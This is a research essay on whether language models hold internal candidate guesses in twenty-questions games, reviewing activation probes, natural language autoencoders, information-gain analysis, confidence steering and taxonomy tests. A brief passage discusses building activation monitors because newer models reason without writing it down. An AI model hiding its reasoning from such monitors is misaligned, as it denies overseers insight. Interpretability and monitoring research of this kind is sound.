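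The token probabilities of the forced answers also included plausible candidates that never appeared in 50 sampled replies, so here too sampling missed some of the alternatives.

### Recognising an answer that never comes up

The gap between what a model can produce and what its activations reveal can be much larger. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who a person's spouse is or which company makes a vehicle. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from each model and added the correct answer to the candidates if it never appeared.

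They then ranked the candidates in several ways. Some used only the model's token probabilities, including the probability of "True" when the prompt asked whether a given answer was correct. Another used a linear classifier that read the activations while the model processed the question together with a candidate answer. The score for a ranking S is the share of pairs in which a correct answer a beats an incorrect answer b:

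K = (number of pairs with S(a) > S(b)) / (number of pairs)

For example, one question asked who makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. Gemma 2 9B gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76, presumably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The two correct candidates ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones formed eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The token probabilities of the answers ranked the correct answer higher in 3 of the 8 pairs, the "True" test in 5, and the classifier in all 8. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples, but the classifier ranked it first.

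Across the three models, the classifier scored an average of 40% higher than the best alternative, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced the correct answer once in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter definition, which also required that the model had produced no correct answer in any wording and that the token probability was below 0.01.

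This is a strong reason not to conclude too much when a name is missing from the model's top guesses. Asking for more guesses may not help, since even a thousand separate guesses can leave out an answer that the classifier ranks first.

Still, these experiments don't show that the correct answer was present in the model before someone supplied it. The classifier read activations from a text that already contained "Volvo Buses", so it detected the model's reaction to a name, just as GPT-4o-mini rejected Rosa Parks when BED-LLM showed it her name. A person may fail to recall an actor's name and still recognise it at once, and it would be odd to say that they had been thinking of it all along. Gekhman and colleagues make a similar comparison with words on the tip of one's tongue. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, because generating and grading so many answers takes a lot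 of computation, so the gap may differ in today's much larger models.

### Information that the model may not use

The information that an activation probe finds may play no part in what the model does, like the information about ink on Yetman's map. This objection applies to every result from an activation probe.

The objection is partly right about the most striking cases in *Inside-Out*, because these are the cases where a classifier can pick out the correct answer from the model's activations but the model almost never gives it. The model therefore isn't using that information effectively to produce answers. It may use some of it to check them, since asking the model whether each candidate answer was true ranked the candidates better than the model's probability of producing them did.

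The evidence is stronger for the secret-word models. Their hints were good enough for another model to guess the word, so something in the network must steer the text towards it. The logit lens also has an advantage over a trained classifier, because it uses the model's own conversion of activations into words and can't learn the task from labelled examples. But the researchers didn't alter the activations they read, so the hints could depend on a different part of the network.

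Sarfati and colleagues also removed one news article at a time, or added a misleading one, and compared the shift in the classifier's reading with the shift in the model's stated probability. Over 1,792 cases, the two shifts had a rank correlation of 0.57 and went in the same direction 84% of the time. When the researchers removed articles, the written reasoning tracked the forecasts much less closely, with a correlation of 0.22. In 107 cases, removing an article clearly changed the forecast, but the reasoning did not reflect this at all. The classifier's reading still moved in the right direction in 79% of those cases.

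This makes it unlikely that the classifier was picking up something irrelevant to the forecast. It doesn't show that the model used the state the classifier read, because removing an article could change the state and the forecast separately. To test that, a researcher has to change the activations while keeping the text the same.

In a guessing game, the timing of such a change could help distinguish the two players. At turn 14, a researcher would weaken the "ukulele" signal at the end of the answerer's reply, leave the signals for "stringed" and "not electronic" intact, and then ask for five guesses. If the model reads from a tally, "ukulele" should drop down the list or disappear. If it works out the names on request, it can derive "ukulele" again from the facts, and the list should hardly change.

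A changed list would be more informative than an unchanged one. A tally might be spread over many positions and layers, so weakening it in one place would leave the rest available, and the list might stay the same only because the researcher missed part of the tally. Weakening "violin" by the same amount would be a useful comparison, because if the intervention had merely damaged the model, the ukulele might drop off the list in both cases.

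### Translating activations into text

A classifier can detect only the property it was trained to detect. In a guessing game, researchers would have to decide in advance to look for a particular answer, such as a ukulele. Several recent tools instead produce words from activations without a fixed list of properties, which would come closer to reading any tally of guesses the model holds.

Interest in reading activations has grown for practical reasons. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand neural networks completely towards safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so its text reveals less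 of its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates activations into text. It uses three copies of the same model:

1. The first copy stays as it is and supplies the activations.
2. The second learns to turn an activation into a written explanation.
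3. The third learns to turn the explanation back into an activation.

Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. An explanation that leaves out something important should make the reconstruction worse.

In one example, the explanations showed Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a couplet with "rabbit" before it reached the end of the line. This is closer to the first player than anything in the guessing-game studies, because the model apparently had the word in advance, without being asked for it. But a poem gives the model a reason to plan, since the rhyme constrains the words that lead up to it. A guesser about to ask a question has less need for a particular name.

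The explanations can also be wrong. They sometimes include details that aren't in the text, such as a made-up quotation about a white jacket. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that the training directly rewards only good reconstructions, not faithful explanations, so they checked their case studies with independent methods. Anthropic advises looking for recurring themes rather than relying on single claims, but a researcher probing for top guesses needs a single claim, such as "the item is probably a ukulele". Each explanation also takes hundreds of tokens, so reading every position of a long game would take a lot of compute.

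In a guessing game, the explanation may also include a guess that the activation does not encode. Suppose the activation at turn 14 encodes only "stringed instrument, not electronic". The copy that writes the explanation is a capable language model, so it might add "perhaps a ukulele", just as the second player would. The reconstruction may not expose the mistake, because the third copy could associate ukuleles with small stringed instruments and produce much the same activation. The problem is likely to be worse with a tool like *LatentQA*, in which a trained decoder answers open-ended questions about activations. Asking the decoder which item the guesser has in mind presupposes a guess, as the original probe does.

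One way to avoid this problem is to train a model to write examples that strongly produce a given activation pattern, instead of explaining the pattern. Feng (2026) did this in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*. Researchers can run these examples through the original model and measure how closely the activations match. The version based on Qwen3.6-27B reproduced new activations better than a natural language autoencoder did.

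In the guitar game, a researcher could compare a text about a ukulele with one about an unnamed small stringed instrument. If the ukulele text came much closer to the activation at the end of the answerer's reply, that would be evidence that the model held a specific guess. If both came equally close, the model may have held only the description.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a successor to the logit lens. The Jacobian lens estimates how small changes in the activations at one layer affect what the model computes later, and uses this to list the concepts present at that layer. The new version discards groups of activations that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than the original did, though they describe the work as preliminary. Because the lens reads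 the activations through one fixed calculation per layer, it is far less able than a language model to introduce a guess that isn't in the activations. A public demonstration runs on Qwen3.6-27B, from the same family as one of the guessers that Filbry and colleagues tested, so researchers could try the lens on a guessing game without access to a closed model.

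## Whether the listed guesses explain the next question

A model could hold a set of candidates before anyone asks for them and still choose its questions without using them. Zhang and colleagues treated the top-five lists as showing the state behind GPT-4's strategy. If they were right, GPT-4's next question should usually divide the guesses it has just listed, because a question with the same answer for all five can't tell them apart.

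### What a question is worth

The usual measure of a question's value is its expected information gain, which Filbry and colleagues take from a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. For a question x, candidates θ and possible replies y, it is:

EIG(x) = H(θ) − Σ P(y | x) × H(θ | x, y)

This is the guesser's present uncertainty minus the uncertainty that will remain after the reply, averaged over the possible replies. An equivalent form is easier to use in a guessing game:

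EIG(x) = H(y | x) − Σ P(θ) × H(y | x, θ)

The last term is the guesser's doubt about how the answerer would reply for a given candidate. If every candidate has one certain reply, that term is zero and the question is worth the entropy of the reply. When candidates with a total probability of p would get a "yes", this comes to:

EIG = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

When replies are certain, a yes-or-no question that splits the candidates evenly yields 1 bit of information, the most it can. The most informative question is therefore the one that divides the candidates most evenly. Choudhury and colleagues compared their own system with this rule for choosing questions.

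A yes-or-no question can't split five equally likely guesses evenly, so it can yield at most 0.97 bits of information about them. The table applies the formula to the guitar game, leaving out turn 10 because it's debatable whether a deck of cards is "used in board games."

| Split of the five guesses | Bits | Turns and questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0.97 | 3 (held in one hand), 6 (metal), 7 (cooking or eating), 8 (leisure), 14 (orchestra) |
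| 1 to 4 | 0.72 | 4 (electronic), 5 (writing or drawing), 12 (an instrument), 15 (a guitar) |
| 0 to 5 | 0 | 1 (living), 2 (man-made), 9 (a specific sport), 11 (music), 13 (stringed) |

Nine of the fourteen questions divide the list. For each of the other five, all five guesses predicted the same reply. The reply matched that prediction at turns 1, 2 and 9, but at turns 11 and 13 it was the opposite, so every guess on the list was wrong. Those two questions were the most productive of the game. The "yes" about music added instruments to the list, and the "yes" about strings added the guitar for the first time.

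Treating the guesses as equally likely may underestimate how informative some questions were. If GPT-4 gave the smartphone half of the probability at turn 4, asking whether the item was electronic had an expected information gain of one bit. But the questions at turns 11 and 13 had an expected gain of zero, however the five guesses are weighted.

The nine successful splits are also weaker evidence than they look, because many properties divide five assorted objects. If each guess independently has a one-in-five chance of having some property, a question about that property yields 0.55 bits on average, the same average as GPT-4's fourteen questions. Its question about electronics divides the list from turn 2 more evenly than the list from turn 4, since the earlier list contains both a computer and a smartphone. A fair test would score each question against lists from other games at the same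 stage. If a question divides those lists as well as it divides the list from its own game, that list does little to explain the question.

Researchers who measure information gain in open games have mostly used candidates other than the player's top guesses. *GuessingGame* considers it implausible to measure each candidate's probability when the hidden object could be anything, so it uses two substitutes. In the first, a second model scores general concepts, such as materials, after each reply. The other filters candidates with a database of common knowledge. Huang and colleagues estimated the gain over a stand-in pool of candidates, and the scores agreed with people's preferences in 76.5% of 200 pairs of questions. These measures show whether a question is good, not whether the guesser chose it by consulting its own guesses. The question about music could score highly on them and still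 have no information gain when measured over GPT-4's list.

### Explaining the question about music

The simplest explanation is that candidates outside GPT-4's top five influenced its question. Suppose that at turn 11 each listed guess had a probability of 8%, and twelve musical items had 2.5% each. None of the musical items would make the list, but together they would hold 30% of the probability. The question about music would then yield 0.88 bits of information on average, more than a question that separates one of five equal guesses from the rest.

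Zhang and colleagues instead see the question as backtracking from guesses that had become too similar. They also had GPT-4 take over a game from a human player who was trying to identify the same guitar but had gone off track guessing electronic devices. GPT-4 immediately asked whether the item was a musical instrument and named the guitar two questions later. GPT-4 did recover, but from the human player's mistake. The transcript had already established that the item was used to play music and was neither a speaker nor a radio, so an instrument was the obvious next thing to ask about.

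A third possibility is that the model asked the question out of habit, without using its candidates. People often sort instruments by whether they have strings, so "Is it a stringed instrument?" is a natural question once the item is known to be an instrument. The list at turn 13 supports this reading. It contained a harmonica, a recorder, a kazoo, maracas and a tambourine, all of which fit the earlier reply that the item can be held in one hand. Few stringed instruments fit that reply comfortably, so the model seems to have used the reply when listing guesses but not when choosing its question.

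GPT-4 also began a game about a printer with almost the same four questions as the guitar game, asking whether the item was living, man-made, held in one hand, and electronic. The repetition suggests a script, but it could also come from a model that chose questions based on its candidate guesses, because the first three replies were the same in both games. In a game about a jigsaw puzzle, GPT-4 got the same first two replies but then asked whether the item was used for communication, so any habit it has is not a strict one.

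### Longer lists and edited dialogues

The explanations predict different results if a researcher asks for thirty guesses before turn 11, or puts an edited list into the dialogue before GPT-4 generates its question.

| Explanation | A list of thirty guesses | An edited list in the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted candidates | Several musical items appear, and the question separates them from the rest | The question changes to divide the new names |
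| Backtracking | Few musical items appear, and the model rates its confidence as low | Similar names prompt a move to a new category, and varied names a question that divides them |
| Habit | The question divides the list no better than it divides lists from other games | The question stays the same |

The longer list has a weakness, because a model that has to write thirty names may run out of games and puzzles and add a harmonica only to reach thirty. Where token probabilities are available, a researcher could check whether "harmonica" was already more likely at turn 11 than non-musical items that fit the replies equally well.

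A test that shows the model an edited list of guesses should also show it the unedited list for comparison, because a response to the edited list may show only that the model uses whatever it reads. If GPT-4 was already working from its five guesses, showing them to it should change little. If it drops the question about music and instead asks one that divides the five names, it probably wasn't relying on them before.

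Written text can influence a model's later choices. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied models that reason before moving through grid worlds described in text. When the researchers transplanted the beginning of the reasoning from one decision into another, the model's forced action followed the transplanted text. Editing the activations during reasoning gave only limited control over the action. Editing a model's listed guesses could likewise change its next question, even if no comparable list had existed inside the network.

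A researcher can test the guesses without showing the model a list by adding one exchange to the dialogue. Before turn 4, the smartphone was the only electronic item among GPT-4's guesses. If the dialogue also contained the question "Is it a smartphone?" and the reply "No", asking whether the item is electronic would no longer divide the four remaining guesses, so a guesser that relied on them should ask something else. A guesser following a habit would probably still ask whether the item is electronic, but so would one whose unlisted candidates included a calculator and a remote control. The researcher would therefore also need the longer list to distinguish between them. Zhang and colleagues report none of these tests.

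### Changing the guesser for the last turn

Zhang and colleagues tested what good play depends on. They took finished games and replayed only the last turn, sometimes with a different model. They assumed that the earlier turns require planning, while the last turn requires only reasoning from the replies to reach a guess. A lost game scores 0. A win scores 1, minus 0.02 for every turn after the fifth, so a win at turn 20 scores 0.70.

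| Earlier turns | Last turn | Things | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 | Vicuna 7B | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Vicuna 7B | GPT-4 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 7B | 0.07 | 0.05 |

GPT-4 could rarely guess the answer from Vicuna's transcripts, which is good evidence that Vicuna's questions had not gathered enough information. Vicuna guessed better from GPT-4's transcripts than from its own, but much worse than GPT-4 did. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a guesser needs both planning and reasoning.

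The comparison may exaggerate the importance of the last turn. The scores for games played by a single model throughout match those in the main benchmark, so they probably come from the original games, not replays. A won game ends with a correct guess. The replacement model gets one attempt at that point, and even GPT-4 might not repeat its own success at a temperature of 0.8. At turn 15 of the guitar game, a second draw might have produced "Is it a ukulele?" Replaying GPT-4's last turn with GPT-4 would show how much of the drop from 0.26 to 0.10 comes from the replay itself.

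The same problem affects the human games. On a set of 30 things, the human players scored 0.20, and GPT-4 scored 0.15 when it took their last turn. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may struggle to interpret how people plan their questions. That could be true, but replacing players on the turn they won would tend to lower the score anyway.

The larger difficulty for the top-guess probe is that "planning" in this experiment means whatever produced the earlier questions. A well-chosen sequence of stock questions would give Vicuna as useful a transcript as questions that GPT-4 had worked out from a set of candidates. The swap can therefore show that GPT-4's questions were useful, but not how GPT-4 chose them.

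Newer models also differ in how well they ask questions and how well they guess. Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished dialogue and found that models whose questions had similar expected information gain could differ substantially in how often they named the item. Some strong models stayed competitive even though they asked many questions with no clear yes-or-no answer for the remaining candidates. A model that lists poor guesses may therefore still ask good questions, and the reverse is also possible.

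### Whether stated and measured states drive decisions

The best evidence that a model acts on an internal state concerns confidence, which is simpler than a set of guesses. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers. They measured each model's confidence in its chosen answer, then asked the questions again and allowed it to decline to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the time, and its earlier confidence was a far better predictor of when it would decline than the difficulty of the question.

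Researchers tested for a causal effect by altering the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They subtracted its average activations on 25 low-confidence questions from those on 25 high-confidence ones, then added or subtracted the difference while it worked on new questions. Unaltered, Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions. The largest shift towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the largest shift towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% between the two extremes, so the change mostly affected how often it answered.

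They estimated that 67% of the effect occurred through a shift in confidence from declining to the real answers. This figure should be interpreted cautiously because they chose the high- and low-confidence questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for declining. Gemma always gave the most likely option, so this gap also determined whether it declined. The experiment clearly shows that the altered state controls the decision to decline, but less clearly that this state is a general sense of confidence separate from that decision.

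Another result from Kumaran and colleagues is more encouraging for probes that ask in words. In a separate request, they showed each model its own answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. These ratings correlated only weakly with the confidence derived from token probabilities (about 0.3 to 0.4), yet for all four models they improved the prediction of when the model would decline. The ratings were not manipulated, so this result is correlational. Still, a reply to a separate request can evidently carry information about later behaviour that the token probabilities do not.

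Stated reasons also have some connection to behaviour, though they are not the best guide to it. Freedman and Toni examined 314 decisions in which the attribute a model named as most important differed from the one its earlier choices implied. Deleting the implied attribute changed the decision 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the named attribute. In a related analysis, the named and implied attributes differed more often when the leading attributes were almost equally important (42.0%) than when one clearly dominated (11.0%). A list of guesses might similarly explain a question better when one candidate is far ahead.

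A model can also have a good estimate and fail to act on it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares a model's payoff in strategic games with the payoff it would have received by responding optimally to its own beliefs. It finds a gap both for beliefs decoded from the model's activations and for beliefs the model stated. The same comparison is possible in the guitar game, where the best question about five equally weighted guesses is worth 0.97 bits and GPT-4's questions averaged 0.55. However, such a gap is a failure to act on good information only if the beliefs are accurate. At turns 11 and 13, all five guesses were wrong, and GPT-4 did better by asking a question it had no reason to ask based on its list.

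Even a belief that researchers can read and manipulate may influence a model's output only in some parts of the network. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a different belief into a model's activations across eight layers and 33 token positions. The model's recommendations changed accordingly, whereas a random vector had hardly any effect. The belief was also readable in higher layers, but changing it there did not steer the recommendations. In the grid worlds, the models reported less uncertainty as they neared a decision, but individual changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in the action they preferred.

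Using a belief to choose a question is harder than using it to decide whether to answer. An unsure model can decline to answer, but a guesser with five good candidates still has to find a property that divides them. *BayesBench* found a similar gap between forming a belief and using it when a larger Llama model identified a user's type better than a smaller one but predicted the user's next rating worse.

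### Rewarding questions that raise the model's belief

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, connected belief and questions through training. Their measure of belief is not a list of guesses. After each reply, they add the words "Is the secret" to the dialogue and read the probability b that the model gives to the true hidden word. The change in belief at turn t is:

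ΔBelief = log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁

This is closely related to expected information gain. If each item determines the reply with certainty, an ideal guesser's probability for the true item rises from b to b / P(reply), so its logarithm rises by −log P(reply). At turn 3 of the guitar game, a "yes" had a probability of 2/5 according to the list. If the hidden item was one of the five guesses, a "yes" would therefore be worth 1.32 bits and a "no" 0.74 bits. The average, weighted by the probability of each reply, is the expected information gain of 0.97 bits.

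Unlike a list of five guesses, this measure can show that the question about music was useful. Even if "guitar" had only a tiny probability at turn 11, the answer "yes" could multiply that probability many times.

Auzina and colleagues first checked whether the measure tracks good play. In games played by DeepSeek-V3.2, two small Qwen3 models that only read the dialogue assigned the hidden word a probability that rose steadily, and rose more in games that DeepSeek won. They then had Qwen3 guessers generate eight questions at each turn, simulated the replies, and kept the question that most increased the hidden word's probability. This improved the success rate of all three models they tested, but it can't be used in a real game because it requires knowing the hidden word.

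During training, the reward at each turn combined the final result of the game, a bonus for any increase in belief, and penalties for faults such as repeated questions. Decreases in belief brought no penalty. The comparison method, StarPO, gave a single reward for the whole game. The table shows average success rates on 433 hidden words not used in training.

| Training | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
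| Imitation of example games only | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Plus StarPO | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| Plus the belief reward | 24.8% | 33.7% |

The much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, without this training, won 14.4% of games on the same words. Guessers trained with the belief reward also repeated themselves less and finished sooner than those trained with StarPO.

These results make it likely that a model's probability for the hidden word is a useful measure of a question's value. They don't show that the model uses this probability to choose its questions. It isn't told the hidden word during play, and training may simply have given it better questioning habits. The smaller model is a reason for caution, because its success rate more than doubled but its belief in the hidden word grew no faster over a game than before training. Auzina and colleagues suggest that the method works best in models whose beliefs are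 better calibrated, but feedback at every turn could also help by itself. Training the same guesser on another model's changes in belief would help separate these possibilities. If it improved just as much, the benefit would not depend on the guesser's own beliefs.

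## Whether orderly narrowing shows a hierarchy of concepts

In the guitar game, GPT-4's lists began with a mix of objects and ended with five stringed instruments. The lists appear to follow a taxonomy from objects to instruments to stringed instruments, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 has one. But a guesser without a taxonomy can produce lists that narrow in the same way.

### What makes a set of categories a taxonomy

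In a taxonomy, the categories nest. Any two categories A and B either have no members in common or one contains the other:

A ∩ B = ∅, A or B

In a hierarchy of concepts, categories that share no members, such as guitars and violins, fall within a broader category, such as stringed instruments. Inclusion must also run one way. Every stringed instrument is an instrument, but some instruments, such as drums, have no strings. In *Semantic Memory Redux*, Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic illustrate this condition with a set of shapes in which everything wavy is black and everything black is wavy. Neither property ranks above the other, because neither covers two different kinds of thing.

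Finally, members inherit the properties of the categories above them, which makes a taxonomy useful. In an example from Murphy and colleagues, a friend gets a muffelet, a new kind of dog. We can infer that it breathes, has four legs and probably barks, even though we have never seen one.

Cross-cutting features violate the nesting condition. A plastic spoon is both a plastic thing and a kitchen thing, but neither category contains the other, since there are also plastic combs and metal spoons.

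Human categories meet these conditions only roughly. Penguins are birds but don't inherit flight. *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories* cites research on folk classifications of plants in which a scrub oak counts as an oak and an oak counts as a tree, but a scrub oak doesn't count as a tree. If people have taxonomies despite such cases, a few exceptions shouldn't rule out a taxonomy in a language model.

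### The 2023 argument

Zhang and colleagues don't set out their argument in steps, but it amounts to this:

1. During a game, GPT-4's top guesses narrow from mixed objects to one kind of thing.
2. GPT-4 asks general questions before specific ones, and in a similar order when it plays for the same item again.
3. An inner taxonomy is the best explanation of this behaviour.
4. GPT-4 therefore has an inner taxonomy, at least in part.

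They conclude cautiously that GPT-4 "may rely on its own implicit taxonomy representation" and that the best models maintain one "to a certain extent". They are less cautious about the third step, stating before they describe any games that a guesser must have a taxonomy to find the right item efficiently among many. If that were true, winning often would be enough to show a taxonomy, and the lists of top guesses would add little.

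The paper's evidence for a similar order of questions comes from repeated games in which the hidden item was a yoga mat. The paper prints two of these games in full. Nine questions appear in both, such as whether the item is living, electronic or a toy. Of the 36 pairs these questions form, 32 come in the same order in both games, so the order is similar.

A fixed checklist would also produce a similar order. In a tree, unlike a checklist, the next question depends on the earlier answers. These two games can't show that difference because they had the same hidden item, and seven of the nine questions they shared got the same reply.

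A game about a bald eagle is better evidence. GPT-4 asked whether the item was a living thing, an animal, a domestic animal, a mammal, a reptile, a bird and a bird of prey. It evidently doesn't use one checklist for every item, and several of these categories nest. The guitar game is more mixed. From turn 11 onwards, GPT-4 asked about music, instruments, stringed instruments and guitars, each within the one before. But the properties it asked about from turn 3 to turn 7, such as being electronic or made of metal, mostly overlapped without nesting.

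### Eight objects and no tree

A toy model shows how a list of guesses can narrow without a taxonomy. The guesser has only the table below, and after each reply it deletes the rows that don't fit.

| Item | Metal? | For the kitchen? | Fits in one hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| fork | yes | yes | yes |
| oven | yes | yes | no |
| key | yes | no | yes |
| bicycle | yes | no | no |
| wooden spoon | no | yes | yes |
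| kitchen table | no | yes | no |
| pencil | no | no | yes |
| sofa | no | no | no |

Suppose the hidden item is the wooden spoon and the guesser asks the questions from left to right. The eight candidates narrow to four (wooden spoon, kitchen table, pencil, sofa), then two (wooden spoon, kitchen table), then one. Someone who saw only these lists might infer a tree in which kitchen things are a branch of non-metal things, with the spoon next to the table.

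If the guesser asks from right to left, the last four candidates are the fork, the key, the wooden spoon and the pencil, and the last two are the fork and the wooden spoon. Kitchen things then look like a branch of small things, with the fork as the spoon's closest relative.

The guesser can open with any of the three questions, then ask either of the remaining two after a "yes" and either after a "no", which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 different trees. Every tree identifies each item in three questions, and each question provides a full bit of information. None of these trees is in the table, because half of the kitchen things are metal and half of the metal things are for the kitchen, so neither category includes the other.

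A guesser that always used the same order would also seem to follow the same tree in every game. The toy model therefore reproduces both the narrowing and the consistency that Zhang and colleagues observed. It doesn't reproduce questions that move from general to specific categories, because each of its features covers exactly half of the items.

A larger table could also produce lists that narrow through truly nested categories, without a stored tree. Suppose the rows for guitar, violin and harp have a "yes" under both "instrument" and "stringed", while the row for drum has a "yes" only under "instrument". Deleting rows would narrow the list from instruments to stringed instruments, although nothing in the table links the two columns. Murphy and colleagues describe a similar theory of human memory, in which people store the features of each concept and the hierarchy is only implicit in those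 features.

### Habits of text and habits of the game

The lists could also become more alike because texts mention similar things together. Once the transcript contains the words "stringed instrument", names such as "ukulele" and "violin" become likely. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, studied this pattern with WordNet, a database that sorts English nouns into categories and subcategories. Words closer together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text more often. Nava and Wyart proved that, under mild conditions, this tendency alone makes simple word vectors separate broad branches first, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones. They found much the same arrangement in the vectors that a small Gemma model uses to choose its next word, and concluded that this arrangement need not come from a mechanism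 specific to hierarchies.

Word association explains the five stringed instruments at turn 14 well, but not why items disappear. The question at turn 4 put the word "electronic" into the transcript, which should have made "smartphone" more likely by association. But the reply was "no", and GPT-4 dropped the smartphone from its guesses. GPT-4 must have used the reply to exclude it, as the toy model does when it deletes rows.

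General questions may come first simply because people play the game that way. A human volunteer trying to identify the same guitar also began by asking whether the item was living and whether it was man-made. Zhang and colleagues think it plausible that a few such games were in the models' training data.

Their training experiments show that a model can pick up this orderly style of questioning by imitation. They trained Vicuna 7B on games played by GPT-3.5, and its success rate in games about things rose from 9% to 13%, or to 23% when they used only the games that GPT-3.5 had won. Another copy, trained only on games about things, also asked more orderly questions about celebrities. When the answer was LeBron James, it asked whether the person was male, a singer, an actor and a sports player before it went through individual sports. Games about things contain little information about how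 to classify celebrities, so the training probably taught a way of asking questions. However, the gain in celebrity wins is too uncertain to measure (19%, give or take 20 percentage points).

The untrained Vicuna 7B shows that a model can seem to narrow its questions in order without following the categories. In one game, it asked whether the item was a living thing, an animal, a mammal, warm-blooded and a primate. The answerer said it wasn't a primate. Vicuna then asked whether "the primate" was a marmoset, whether the marmoset was a rodent, whether the rodent was a squirrel and whether the squirrel was a rabbit. The questions sound like steps down a tree, but they ignore the replies and the relations between the animals. GPT-4 was a much stronger model and rarely made such mistakes in the published games, so its questions may well have reflected more knowledge of the categories.

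### A list of items leaves out the categories

A taxonomy relates items to the categories above them. The probe prompts the model for "concrete entities", so the lists contain the items but not those relations. A reader who sees the five instruments at turn 14 adds the category "stringed instruments", or takes it from the question GPT-4 had just asked.

Broader names occasionally appear in the lists, but only as additional guesses. At turn 9 of the guitar game, GPT-4 listed both "puzzle" and "Rubik's cube", although a Rubik's cube is a puzzle. GPT-4 may have used "puzzle" to mean only jigsaw puzzles, but nothing in the list shows that one name could include the other.

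The items can also appear to be organized by material rather than by a taxonomy of kinds. At turn 7, after being told that the item wasn't metal, GPT-4 listed a paper book, a wooden spoon, a plastic toy, a glass cup and a porcelain plate. Each of the five is made of a different material.

### The yoga mat games

Material had an even stronger effect in the yoga mat games. GPT-4 lost all five that Zhang and colleagues ran. Each time, it asked whether the item was made of plastic, and the answerer said yes. In the two games they print in full, this happened at turn 14 and turn 7, and GPT-4's final guesses were a plastic comb and a glue stick.

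For another yoga mat game, they also published GPT-4's top three guesses at every turn. Before the question about plastic, the lists included a book, a pencil and a wooden spoon. Afterwards, every guess was a plastic object, such as a water bottle, toy car, hanger or shoe rack. GPT-4's last guess was a plastic ruler, even though the answerer had already said the item was not for an office or for education.

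Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 has a stereotype of plastic items that leaves out yoga mats. Word association is a similar explanation, since people often write "plastic comb" but rarely "plastic yoga mat". The answerer may also have contributed by saying in this game that the item was not for entertainment or leisure. A guesser that took this reply strictly might have stopped considering exercise equipment.

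The games weaken the inference from orderly narrowing to a taxonomy. The lists narrowed to plastic things about as neatly as the lists in the guitar game narrowed to stringed instruments. Yet a comb, a toy car and a shoe rack have little in common besides their material, and belong to different branches of any ordinary taxonomy of objects. A feature that cuts across categories can evidently organise the guesses just as a category can. The games don't show that GPT-4 lacks a taxonomy, though, because someone with a perfect taxonomy of household objects could still wrongly believe that yoga mats aren't plastic.

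### Tests that would separate the explanations

A researcher could introduce a new member of a category, like the muffelet, by telling the guesser before the game only that a "dorvel" is a stringed instrument. Unlike a table with no row for the dorvel, a guesser with a taxonomy should be able to consider the dorvel when the replies point to instruments, drop it if the item has no strings, and infer that people make and play dorvels.

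A model might still pass by copying what it knows about a typical stringed instrument, so the test also needs atypical members of a category and non-members that resemble it. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) built such comparisons in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*. On a measure derived from human judgments, a bee is more similar to the category "bird" (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82). A model that learns that birds have some invented property should extend it to the penguin and not the bee if it uses a taxonomy, but would favour the bee if it uses similarity alone.

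Questions that cut across branches would test how easily the guesser can use different properties. In a tree that stores properties with categories, a reply about strings removes or keeps a whole branch, but a reply about plastic requires checking items in many branches. A guesser using such a tree should therefore make more mistakes after cross-cutting replies, whereas a flat table handles both kinds in the same way. The researcher would have to match the questions for familiarity and for how many items they exclude. The researcher could also give the same two replies in both orders. If the guesses after "plastic" and then "for exercise" differ from those after the reverse order, the guesser isn't simply deleting whatever doesn't fit.

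The replacement for an excluded guess can be informative too. Suppose the reply to "Is it a dolphin?" is "no", in a game where the other replies fit a shark and a sea otter equally well. A shark looks more like a dolphin, but a sea otter is a mammal, as a dolphin is. Over many such cases, the researcher could fit the model:

log odds of replacement = β₀ + β₁ × (shared features) + β₂ × (same category)

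If only shared features matter, β₂ should be about zero. A clearly positive β₂ would mean that replacements stay within a category more often than the shared features predict. But the result depends on which features the researcher counts. If they include being warm-blooded, producing milk and everything else that distinguishes mammals, adding the category may not improve the prediction.

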